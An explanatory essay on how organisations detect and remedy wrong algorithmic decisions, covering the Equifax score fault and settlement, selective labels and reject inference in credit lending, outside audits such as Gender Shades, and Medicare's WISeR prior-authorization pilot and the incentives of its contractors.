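When a coding fault affected credit scores, Equifax initially left people to find out for themselves whether theirs had been affected. The trade press reported the fault in May 2022, and wider coverage followed in August, according to Entrepreneur's *An Equifax ‘Coding Issue’ Messed Up the Credit Scores of Millions*. In a statement on August 4, Equifax (2022) advised people who had applied for credit during the fault and thought it might have affected the decision to ask the lender.

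Few applicants could have known to ask. Their credit reports contained no error, and a new score would look normal because Equifax had fixed the fault in April. A notice explaining the refusal might have relied on the same wrong data. The next day, lawmakers asked why Equifax had failed to notify the people affected, according to Senator Warren's office (2022).

Under the 2026 settlement, Equifax has 28 days from preliminary approval to give an administrator a list of the people affected, with the latest email and postal addresses in its records. The administrator emails everyone it can and posts letters to the rest. The list is based on Equifax's 2022 analysis, so Equifax could probably have contacted many of these people four years earlier.

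Equifax had some reason to hesitate before writing to all four million people. Most of them probably received the same decision they would have with a correct score, and a letter to everyone would have caused needless worry and many calls to lenders. Equifax could have started with the 600,000 whose scores were at least 10 points too low and told them which lenders had received the wrong score and when, so that they would have known whom to ask.

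### What they received

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, through action by either the responsible party or the person harmed. Repair corrects it, and reparation compensates for it. Prevention reduces harm before it happens. A company can provide one without the others, as the two cases show.

| Response | Equifax | QRISK2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Fixed the fault by April 8, 2022 | TPP disabled the calculator in May 2016 and fixed it in June |
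| Repair | Sent corrected scores, which some lenders and insurers used to correct customers' terms | GPs reviewed records and offered treatment where necessary |
| Reparation | $100 million settlement, awaiting final approval | The 2017 programme paid practices, not patients |
| Prevention | Agreed to code reviews and staff training | TPP agreed to an in-depth review of its systems |

Compensation from Equifax has taken more than four years so far. A federal court gave the settlement preliminary approval on August 17, 2026, and will hold a final hearing on January 22, 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*, a page by Gibbs Mura, one of the law firms representing the class. Equifax denies breaking the law.

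$100 million divided among four million people is $25 each, before legal fees and administrative costs. The fund will pay only those who submit a claim form within 90 days of the first notices. If one in ten does, each could receive up to $250. Anyone who neither claims nor opts out will get nothing and still lose the right to sue over the error.

The distribution plan in the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* pays claimants a flat amount, regardless of how much they lost. An applicant who lost a mortgage would get the same as someone whose score changed by a few points and who still got the same loan. People whose scores were too high could also claim. Measuring four million individual losses would have used up much of the fund, and many claimants could not have proved theirs. But a flat payment does little for the people the error hurt most.

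Some of the money in the earlier settlements went to public authorities. Equifax paid Pennsylvania $485,000, all of it in penalties and investigation costs. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* imposed a $15 million penalty, although that order mainly concerned how the company handled disputes about credit reports. Penalties may encourage a company to test more carefully, but they do not make up for an applicant's loss.

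Equifax's chief executive told investors in June 2022 that the impact would be "quite small, not something that is meaningful to Equifax". The company later complained that news reports had taken this out of context, because he was talking about its finances. That is a fair reading of the full quotation, which also illustrates financial materiality, the standard of judging an error by its effect on the company's finances.

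Compensation of any kind seems to be unusual. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined the responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository:

| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
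| Compensation | 65 | 6% |

Public statements were the most common response but often the least useful, because they include denials as well as apologies. The study reports a "remedy" in 15% of incidents, but this category combines penalties with compensation, so it overstates how often the people harmed received anything. In one of the 65 cases with compensation, which resembles the mistaken eviction record, General Information Services and a subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief over inaccurate background checks.

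The 6% can't be read as the chance that a harmed person gets paid, because the news reports behind AIAAIC's entries may omit private refunds, and some of the lawsuits had not finished. The collection also includes incidents in which nobody would expect a payment, such as a chatbot posting offensive messages. A language model classified the responses, and its labels matched those of human coders on 87% of the actions they checked. Because compensation is so rare, a few mistakes could noticeably change its share. Still, statements outnumber payments eight to one, and classification errors alone would not easily explain so wide a gap.

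### Losses that a look-back cannot reverse

The longer it takes to find the people affected by an error, the less of the harm can be repaired. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses an applicant a $300,000 mortgage at 4%, and by the time she gets another offer the rate is 6%. Over a 30-year loan, her payments would be about $366 a month higher, or almost $4,400 a year. Correcting her score would not bring back the old rate. The first lender could still offer her 4%, but only if it found her and was willing to bear the cost. By then, the house she wanted might already have been sold.

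Wells Fargo found its mistake through an internal review and disclosed it to investors. Some of the borrowers it had wrongly refused easier terms had already lost their homes to foreclosure. The bank offered compensation, but it could not simply return a house that now belonged to someone else. How much each family should receive is also hard to determine, because some borrowers would have fallen behind again even on the easier terms. If the bank had rechecked each refusal before foreclosing, it could have corrected the decision while the family still had the house.

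In Michigan, claimants and their lawyers did much to expose the error by challenging the fraud findings. The state had taken money from people's wages and tax refunds, and later returned money to many of them. Repayment is a good remedy for people who could manage without the money in the meantime, but a poor one for someone who missed rent payments, lost her flat and then had an eviction on her record. To trace that harm, a review of her case would have to include records held by landlords and tenant-screening companies.

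The QRISK2 review allowed patients who had missed out on statins to start them in 2016, but it could not undo any harm from the years without them. The MHRA (2016) considered the overall risk to the affected patients low, and TPP expected that most of the errors had been too small to change anyone's treatment, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed.

The four groups in NHS England's letter were for patients whose treatment a GP could still change. If a patient had died of a heart attack in 2013 after the calculator underestimated her risk, she would not have been in any of the groups, because there was no treatment left to review. To find her, someone would have had to rerun the calculator on the records of patients who had died. Even then, nobody could have told her family whether a statin would have saved her.

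## Which wrong decisions does the decision-maker never see?

An organisation can only review the errors it knows about. In the invented example, the lender can see from its records that 30 of the 600 approved applicants defaulted, but not that 100 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, because they never received a loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which the data include the true outcome only for the cases that the decision-maker approved or acted on.

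Without further assumptions, the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 0 to 400. The lender knows that 570 of its 1,000 decisions were right, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. (The example could give a figure of 87% only because its applicants are invented.) At $3,000 each, the refused applicants could have lost anywhere from nothing to $1.2 million in total. Assuming that they were no safer as a group than the approved applicants barely narrows the range. Since 95% of approved applicants repaid, up to 380 of the 400 refused applicants might also have repaid.

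Real lenders can refuse a much larger share. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assembles 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them, or 86%, and none of those has a repayment outcome. Of the 53,367 loans it issued, 8,644 ended in default. All 180,903 applicants with a recorded credit score below 660, the minimum that year, were rejected, so the data contain no similar borrowers to compare them with.

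The missing outcomes can change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models by the average size of their worst 5% of errors. Among approved applicants, a model that counted each default twice in training had the lowest average, at 0.661 against 0.795 and 0.801. When Mansouri added estimates for the rejected applicants, the same model had the highest, at 0.813 against 0.733 and 0.805. Those estimates depend on extrapolating from borrowers to people unlike them. The measure is also a poor way to choose a model by itself, since predicting a 50% chance of default for every applicant would score 0.25 and beat all three.

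### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders have long used reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, describe several versions:

- **Hard cutoff:** The lender trains a model on approved applicants, scores the refused ones with it, and labels everyone above a chosen risk as a defaulter.
- **Parcelling:** The lender sorts refused applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each band, which can be higher than the rate among approved applicants with similar scores.
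- **Reweighting:** The lender labels nobody, but gives more weight in training to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones.

Using a hard cutoff to label people who were refused can be circular. If the invented lender labelled them with the same model and cutoff it had used to refuse them, it would count all 400 as defaulters and find no wrong refusals.

Reweighting works only if refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved ones with the same recorded details. That is plausible when software made every decision from those details, but much less so when a loan officer overruled the software because of something outside the record, such as a court judgment for an unpaid debt. Parcelling can allow for a difference in repayment rates, but the lender has to guess its size. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) points out that no weighting scheme can create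 information from cases whose outcome nobody observed.

Kozodoi and colleagues could check their estimates because a micro-lender had approved some loans at random. They concluded that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve credit scores. They had more success with a method for evaluating models, which simulates many possible sets of outcomes for the refused applicants and measures performance across all applicants. Using it to decide how many applicants to approve raised profit by about 8%, though higher profit doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong refusals.

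A lender can also estimate a range for how many refused applicants would have repaid, instead of a single number. Mansouri sets a limit on how far the odds of default among refused applicants can differ from the odds among approved applicants with the same details. Suppose 20% of approved applicants with a certain profile default, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the odds for refused applicants could be up to twice as high or half as high, their default rate would be between 11% and 33%, so between 67 and 89 of every 100 would have repaid. Allowing a threefold difference widens that range to between 57 and 92.

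The data cannot show which limit is right, and a limit that is too tight gives false confidence. Mansouri tested this by hiding the outcomes of about 55% of the issued loans, with defaults more likely to be hidden. An analysis that assumed no difference between hidden and visible loans ranked the models in all 120 comparisons, but 16 of the rankings were wrong. With the correct threefold limit, none of the rankings were wrong, but 83 comparisons were left undecided.

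Reject inference, in which a lender guesses whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, requires little from the lender beyond its analysts' time. When the guesses are too pessimistic, applicants bear the harm, because a model trained on defaults that were only guessed will keep refusing people who resemble those rejected applicants.

### Following refused applicants on their other loans

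A refused mortgage applicant may still have a credit card or a car loan, and her payments on those are a clue to how she would have handled the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, applied this idea to US mortgage applicants, using the anonymised credit reports of 50 million people. They counted an applicant as a likely defaulter if she fell at least 90 days behind on another loan within two years of applying.

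One study found that a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default less accurately for some groups than for others. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people who default as riskier than people who do not, was 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for low-income applicants. A less accurate score is too high for some people and too low for others, so more applicants who would repay fall below the cutoff.

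Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and reweighted the data so that each group counted equally, but this did almost nothing to close the gap. About half of the gap came from what was in the credit files. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Refusing people credit can keep their files thin, because they can't build a record of repayment without borrowing.

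In a simulation of mortgage lenders' decisions, making minority applicants' credit scores as precise as other applicants' raised the minority approval rate by eight percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders refusing fewer people they would have approved had they known the applicants' true risk. For low-income applicants, the approval gap shrank by only 0.8 percentage points. The simulation assumes perfect competition between lenders and a bell-shaped spread of risk, so these results are less certain than the finding about noise.

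The approach depends on other loans being a good stand-in for a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson confirmed that defaults on the two were closely related among approved applicants, but nobody can check this for refused applicants. They also counted an application as refused if no new mortgage followed within three quarters, which would include people who changed their minds. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other credit product. The analysis leaves out the rest, who had the least evidence in their favour.

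Whoever runs such a study pays for the data, and applicants give up some privacy. Applicants who were wrongly refused a mortgage still bear their losses, because finding their cases in anonymised records does not reverse the refusals.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Suppose the invented lender has two loan officers and randomly assigns 500 applicants to each. The strict officer approves 250, of whom 7 default, and the lenient one approves 350, of whom 23 default. The strict officer has therefore approved 243 borrowers who repay, and the lenient one 327.

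Because chance decided who went to whom, both officers should have had about the same number of good applicants. The strict officer must therefore have refused at least 84 people who would have repaid. The 150 people refused by the lenient officer could all be good or all be bad, so the total number of wrong refusals is somewhere between 84 and 384. The upper limit has hardly moved, but the lender can no longer suppose that it makes no wrong refusals. (With groups this small, luck could shift both limits somewhat.)

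*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows when such comparisons give an exact answer and when they give only a range. The answer is exact only if the amount officers disagree about an applicant is unrelated to unrecorded facts that affect her chance of repaying. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong, and it does seem unlikely to hold in lending, because officers probably disagree most about borderline cases. They also describe earlier work that treats a case as a bad risk if several decision-makers consistently reject it. If the decision-makers all reject an applicant because of the same mistaken belief, that method labels her a bad risk even if she would have repaid.

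One decision-maker can also become more lenient for a time. US regulators examine banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages lending in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an exam. Blattner and Nelson used the timing of these exams to estimate how often the extra borrowers, who were mostly refinancing, defaulted. About 6.9% of the minority borrowers and 6.3% of the others defaulted within two years, so more than nine in ten of the people who got a loan only because an exam was coming did not default in that time. Refusing them might still have made sense for the bank, since one mortgage default can wipe out the profit on many good loans.

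Research funding offers a similar comparison. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), US stimulus money briefly let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute relax its funding cutoff. The money paid for 165 grants that the institute's ranking would have rejected, alongside 458 that met the cutoff, so taxpayers bore the cost of learning how the 165 turned out.

Comparing past decisions costs the lender little, because the applicants whom strict officers refused have already been harmed. But the comparison only works if decision-makers differ in strictness, so a lender whose software applies one cutoff to everyone can't use it to find mistaken refusals.

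### Approving some applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the system would refuse. The lender then needs no theory about how they differ from its borrowers. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found in experiments on three real-world datasets that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how badly the missing outcomes were distorting a model, "at near-zero cost". They also found that accuracy, the usual measure, was highest when the lender approved none of these applicants, but the quality of the refusals improved when it approved some.

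Whether the cost is near zero depends on the lender. In the invented example, three quarters of the refused applicants would default, and the lender would lose $4,000 on each, while each applicant who repaid would bring in only $600. The table shows what the lender would learn if a random sample repaid at exactly the expected rate.

| Random approvals | Repaid | Likely range of wrong refusals per 400 | Net cost to lender |
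|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 2 | 13–260 | $22,800 |
| 20 | 5 | 35–196 | $57,000 |
| 100 | 25 | 68–139 | $285,000 |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last row would take five rounds of 1,000 applications at a rate of 5%.) A sample of 20 is enough to show that wrong refusals are common, but it would cost about a quarter of the $222,000 the lender earns from its 600 ordinary loans. The lender would also have to wait to see who repaid the loans.

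Borrowers share the cost. Among the 20, the five who repay each avoid a $3,000 loss, but the 15 who default each lose $2,000. They asked for the loans, although they may not have known that the lender expected them to default. A lender running the experiment honestly would tell them, and might offer smaller loans or waive the fees.

Sampling close to the cutoff is much better for both the lender and the applicants. If the lender approved 20 applicants with a 20% chance of default, it would lose about $6,400 on average, while the applicants as a group would come out $40,000 ahead. But the lender would learn little from their repayments about people further below the cutoff.

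*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes a method that limits the share of approvals that may turn out to be wrong. It adds exploratory approvals only if the share would stay within the limit even if all of them failed. The invented lender starts with 30 wrong approvals out of 600, or 5%. With a limit of 8%, it could add 19 exploratory loans, because if all 19 defaulted, 49 of its 619 approvals would be wrong, or 7.9%.

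Keswani and colleagues tested the method on data about 251,000 Californians, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for repayment. The four versions earned an average of 71,500 to 74,700 per round, compared with 71,100 for a model that did not explore and 75,700 for an ideal model trained on everyone's outcomes. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so exploring does not appear to have noticeably reduced revenue. Three earlier exploration methods earned far less, and two of them lost money. But in the simulation, the loss from a wrong approval was only two and a half times the gain from a right one. For the invented lender it is almost seven times, which makes exploring more expensive.

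### When the model changes the applicants

A lender that retrains its model on its own borrowers can make the model less accurate. Suppose ten applicants would all repay, but only one has a long credit history. The lender approves only her, and she repays. A model retrained on her case will treat a long history as a strong sign of repayment, although the other nine would have repaid without one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that a single round of retraining can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

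Applicants also respond to the model. Some may open extra accounts to look more experienced without becoming more likely to repay, while others may improve their finances. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, repeated retraining would, under certain conditions, settle on a model that fits the applicants it attracts. That guarantee no longer holds when the lender sees only the outcomes of people it approved.

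Valdrighi and colleagues propose using real outcomes for approved applicants and a range of possible repayment rates for refused ones. The lender trains the model to do well even in roughly the worst case within that range. They prove that this keeps the model within a limited distance of the one that full information would produce, and in a lending simulation it performed almost as well. But the range has to contain the true rate. A range of 0% to 100% always does, but it offers little protection. The worst case is also defined by prediction error, so harm to a refused applicant counts only if the lender includes it.

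### Jobs, medical tests and trades

An employer who rejects a good candidate never sees her do the job. She may do well elsewhere, but her success would also reflect another firm's training and management. Hiring at random would be more informative, but the employer would pay wages to people who turn out to be unsuitable, and those people might have left other jobs to take these.

In medicine, hospitals often don't learn the outcomes of patients who were never tested. Suppose a hospital's tool recommends a heart scan for 100 of 1,000 patients, and the scans find disease in 40 of those 100. The hospital knows that 60 scans were unnecessary, but not how many of the other 900 patients have the disease. Unlike the repayment of a loan that was never made, the disease exists whether or not anyone tests for it. Some of the missed patients will later seek care for symptoms, perhaps at a different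 hospital.

Linking records between hospitals could therefore recover some of the missing outcomes, and choosing carefully which ones to look for would help. In Mansouri's experiment with hidden loan outcomes, recovering the most informative 16% of outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's worst errors, compared with 16% of the uncertainty when the outcomes were chosen at random. For patients who never return to any hospital, the hospital could scan a small random sample of those the tool passed over. The hospital would pay for the scans, and healthy patients would bear the inconvenience and the risk of a false alarm.

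Some decision-makers can see both kinds of error. *Outcome-Classified Precision Auditing of Filter Rules in Algorithmic DEX Trading* (2026) describes software that decides which cryptocurrency tokens to buy. After rejecting a token, the software records its price every 15 to 30 minutes for the first hour, then less often, for up to 24 hours. This is possible because the token has a market price whether or not the trader buys it. The record stops early if the token disappears from the price feed.

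Even when every decision is recorded, uneven review of the recordings can hide mistakes. The NBA, the US basketball league, reviews referees' decisions from the last two minutes of games. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) notes that the league's reports cover the fouls that referees called but only a selection of those they let pass. The league does not publish the chance that a given non-call is included, so missed fouls are hard to count even though they happened on camera.

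## Does testing suffer when someone else bears the harm?

A lender could learn more about its wrong refusals by approving some applicants at random or by buying data on applicants' other loans, but both cost money. An organisation that considers only its own costs will stop testing when the next test would cost more than it expects to save. If part of the saving goes to other people, it will stop too early.

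### The price of the next test

The invented lender's 100 wrong refusals cost it $60,000 and cost the applicants $300,000. Suppose the lender could spend $50,000 to test its score, fix the faults it found and halve the number of wrong refusals. That would save the lender $30,000 and the applicants $150,000, a total of $180,000. But the lender would end up $20,000 worse off, so it skips the test.

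The same lender would pay $50,000 for a test that halved its wrong approvals. Wrong approvals cost it $120,000, so the test would save it $60,000 and leave it $10,000 ahead, while borrowers would save another $30,000. The lender therefore pays to prevent $90,000 of losses but declines to pay the same amount to prevent $180,000, because it chooses tests based on its own losses.

More generally, suppose a test costs *C*, saves the organisation *S* and saves everyone else *E*. The organisation runs the test only when *S* is greater than *C*, but the test is worth running for everyone combined when *S* + *E* is greater than *C*. For the lender's wrong refusals, any test costing between $30,000 and $180,000 would be worth running for everyone combined, but the lender would not run it.

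Cheaper tests shrink the problem without removing it. Suppose the lender can test in rounds, each costing $10,000 and halving the wrong refusals that remain (fractions are averages):

| Round | Wrong refusals left | Lender saves | Lender and applicants save |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| 2 | 25 | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| 3 | 12.5 | $7,500 | $45,000 |
| 4 | 6.3 | $3,750 | $22,500 |
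| 5 | 3.1 | $1,875 | $11,250 |
| 6 | 1.6 | $938 | $5,625 |

The lender stops after the second round, with 25 wrong refusals left. If everyone's savings are counted, it should continue through the fifth, which would leave about three. In practice it might not start at all, because the profit it loses on wrong refusals never appears in its books.

A provider may have more reason to test than any one of its customers. If ten similar lenders buy the same score, a single $50,000 test could save them $300,000 in total, and the provider could recover the cost by charging a little more. But the lenders would pay more only if they could tell that the score had improved, and they would still pay nothing for the $1.5 million that applicants would save.

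This reasoning assumes that the organisation knows roughly what a test will find, which it usually doesn't. Uncertainty may lead a cautious firm to test more than the average harm justifies, because it fears a rare disaster. Another firm may avoid testing because a fault it knows about is harder to leave unfixed.

### A cut-off no accuracy test would question

The lender's share of the losses also affects whom it refuses, even when its score works perfectly. It refuses anyone with more than about a 13% chance of default, but if it counted everyone's losses, it would refuse only people above 37.5%.

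The score can be right about the risk of every applicant between those two figures, so an accuracy test will show no error. Some of the lender's 100 wrong refusals are presumably of this kind, so better testing could not eliminate them all. To prevent these refusals, the lender would have to change what it counts as a loss.

Making the lender pay for only one kind of error can move its cut-off too far. If it had to cover the $3,000 that each wrongly refused applicant loses, but not borrowers' losses on bad loans, a wrong refusal would cost it $3,600 and a wrong approval $4,000, so its cut-off would rise to 47%. It would then approve an applicant with a 45% chance of default, even though the expected loss across both parties is $2,700 if she is approved and $1,980 if she is refused. If the lender also counted the $2,000 that a borrower loses by defaulting, the cut-off would be 37.5%.

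### Reputation, ethics and customers who leave

The lender needs another $20,000 of expected savings before the $50,000 test pays for itself. Avoiding bad publicity could provide those savings. If a scandal would cost the lender $1 million, the test breaks even once it lowers the chance of a scandal by two percentage points. But errors can't cause a scandal unless someone notices them, and refused applicants rarely do. Reputation is therefore a much stronger reason to prevent a false gun alert at a school than to prevent a hundred mistaken loan refusals that go unnoticed.

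An organisation can also protect its reputation by means other than testing. US health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. Denials make the public angry. According to Undark (2026), private insurers promised in 2025 to "reduce the volume of medical services subject to prior authorization" by 2026. Fewer decisions mean fewer wrong ones, which is good for patients, but the promise does not cover checking the decisions that remain.

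Professional ethics can lead people to run tests that make no financial sense for their employer. A doctor may refuse to use a tool until someone has checked it on patients like hers, and a data scientist may spend a week on an error that costs the company nothing. Their ethics have the most effect when they can block the launch.

A company loses customers over its errors only if the people harmed are its customers or have some influence over them. A wrongly refused borrower leaves, but the lender loses just $600. A tenant-screening company's customers are landlords, who bear little of the harm from a wrong report. In health care, doctors and hospitals can leave an insurer's network partly on their patients' behalf. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) describes key providers leaving the networks of Medicare Advantage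 plans after reports of AI-assisted blanket denials. These plans are private alternatives to the government's Medicare insurance. An insurer without enough hospitals has trouble selling its plans, so the threat of providers leaving is more serious than one patient's complaint.

### When outsiders publish the error rates

An outside audit can damage a company's reputation by exposing errors that previously did the company no harm. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, classified the gender of people in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. Each system misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men but many of the darker-skinned women.

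Buolamwini and Gebru published the results in early 2018. Later that year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Repeat audit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
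| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies improved a great deal within months, while Amazon and Kairos performed much as the named companies had before. That is fairly good evidence that publicity worked, since all five could have fixed the same problem earlier. It isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, and they might also have been improving. Amazon disputed the results, saying that the audit had tested facial analysis and not the facial recognition it sold for identifying people. Because the second audit used the same photographs as the first, it can't show how far the improvement extended to other faces or tasks.

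After the audits, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, Amazon stopped selling its version to US police the same year, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender classification. The first two decisions came during protests over policing, so the audits were at most one of the causes. The withdrawals meant that a third round of audits could not be run on the same terms.

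This kind of audit was possible because anyone could send photographs to the companies' software and count the mistakes. An outsider can't do that with most systems that score borrowers or review insurance requests. To get the records, researchers would need the organisation's permission, a regulator's help or a lawsuit.

### Paid from the spending they prevent

A pilot programme in US Medicare, the government health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, has contracts that create the incentive problem. The programme, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is scheduled to run through 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired six technology companies to review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including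 steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

Traditional Medicare applied prior authorization to less than 1% of its spending on outpatient and doctors' services in 2023, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. Under WISeR, a doctor can request authorization before treating a patient, in which case the contractor's system assesses the request, or treat the patient first and submit a claim, which the contractor reviews before Medicare pays. Either way, the regional company that processes Medicare claims has to follow the contractor's decision.

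There is a good argument for reviewing these procedures. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so a doctor can earn more by doing more, at taxpayers' expense. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, cites an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. Patients also bear the side effects of procedures they didn't need. A wrong approval therefore also causes harm, though a patient in pain will usually feel a wrong denial more.

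The problem is how CMS pays its contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) that each contractor receives a share of the spending it prevents. The companies that ordinarily process claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a denial. Courthouse News quotes a figure of up to 20% for the contractors' share.

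Suppose a procedure costs $1,000 and the contractor gets 20%. If it approves the request, it earns nothing. If it denies the request and the denial stands, it earns $200. CMS included three main safeguards, and each helps less than it might appear to:

- **Review by a clinician.** Software can approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make the final decision to deny one. This is a real check, and it makes denials more expensive to process. The clinician still works for a company that earns money from denials.
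- **Loss of payment after an appeal.** If the patient wins, the contractor loses its $200. It does not pay a penalty on top, so it is no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of the work. If one in ten wrongly denied patients appeals and wins, a wrong denial still brings in $180 on average.
- **Pay cuts for poor quality.** CMS scores contractors on the speed and accuracy of their decisions. But according to EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A contractor could offset a 10% cut by increasing the denials it is paid for by 11%.

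Doctors can also resubmit a denied request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If the contractor then approves it and Medicare pays, no spending has been averted, so the contractor should earn nothing. This protects patients whose doctors have time to keep trying.

According to Moneywise, CMS has told reporters that contractors are "prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates". Contractors can comply with that rule and still have an incentive to deny requests. Their pay depends on the money saved, not the percentage of requests denied, but each additional denial that stands adds to the savings.

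Patients and doctors cannot easily take their business elsewhere. GAO found that participation is "largely involuntary" for doctors who provide these services in the six states. A patient could switch to a private Medicare Advantage plan, but prior authorization is common there, and many of those insurers hire technology firms to make the decisions, according to the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research centre.

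### Denials and delays

CMS told contractors to answer requests within 72 hours. Within weeks it was writing to four of the six about their performance. EFF obtained the letters through its lawsuit, and Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes them along with the companies' replies:

| Contractor and state | CMS's complaint, 2026 | Reply |
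|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: its portal was still not working, despite an extension to February 5 | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed a rushed start and technical problems, and said it was meeting deadlines as of February 28 |
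| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17: it had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its denial patterns raised questions | None in the release |

Zyter added that its technical problems had not affected the clinical review. But a correct decision doesn't help a patient if nobody sends it to her doctor. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if the company missed the deadlines for a corrective plan. It also required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, according to the law firm Parker Poe's client alert *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). These actions suggest that CMS was doing its job, but it might have found the missing letters earlier if it had tested the process before launch.

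Some waits were far longer than the letters suggest. EFF found one request left unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey that Hanson also cites, 16 Washington hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The state hospital association ran the survey and a senator critical of the programme published it, so the hospitals may not be typical, but CMS's own letters make such delays believable.

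The denial counts are harder to interpret because they don't show why requests were denied. EFF reports that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. CMS chose these procedures because it thought doctors overused them, so a high denial rate might mean the review was working. It might also mean doctors had left out a document, or that the contractor was refusing necessary care.

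Doctors did perform fewer of the targeted procedures. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*, which compared the six states with the rest of the country over the programme's first six months:

| Procedures | Change in WISeR states | Change in other states |
|---|---:|---:|
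| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other procedures in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Procedures CMS planned to include but did not | −2% | +5% |

In the last row, the procedures that escaped review did not fall sharply. They should have if doctors in the six states had been cutting back generally, so the programme probably caused most of the drop. But the effect faded between the first and second quarters, perhaps because doctors learned what paperwork the contractors wanted or because delayed patients were eventually treated. Neprash and Barnett could not determine whether the procedures that didn't happen would have been wasteful.

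Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle with a painful spinal condition, was due to have a steroid injection as part of a larger procedure. His doctors asked for approval three times, sending more documents, and were denied each time, according to Knowles. Magnuson was outraged to learn that AI had made the decision. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each denial, but it isn't clear from Knowles's account whether one did or whether the denials were wrong.

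Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, eventually got his injection. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that he drove two and a half hours to Oklahoma City in February, learned there that he needed approval, and returned about a month later. The two trips took ten hours. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. A count of denials would leave out his delay and extra travel because he got the injection.

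The records include complaints from doctors' offices about patients crying in pain while they waited. Those complaints deserve weight, although doctors also lose income when Medicare won't pay. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that patients lost medically necessary care, or how individual patients fared. Finding out would require following the people whose requests the contractors denied or delayed, including those who gave up. Congressional Democrats asked CMS in June to release more data on the programme (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

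### What is known about the testing

Slow answers and high denial counts don't show how thoroughly anyone tested the software, because a system can deny many requests or approve all of them whether or not it was tested well.

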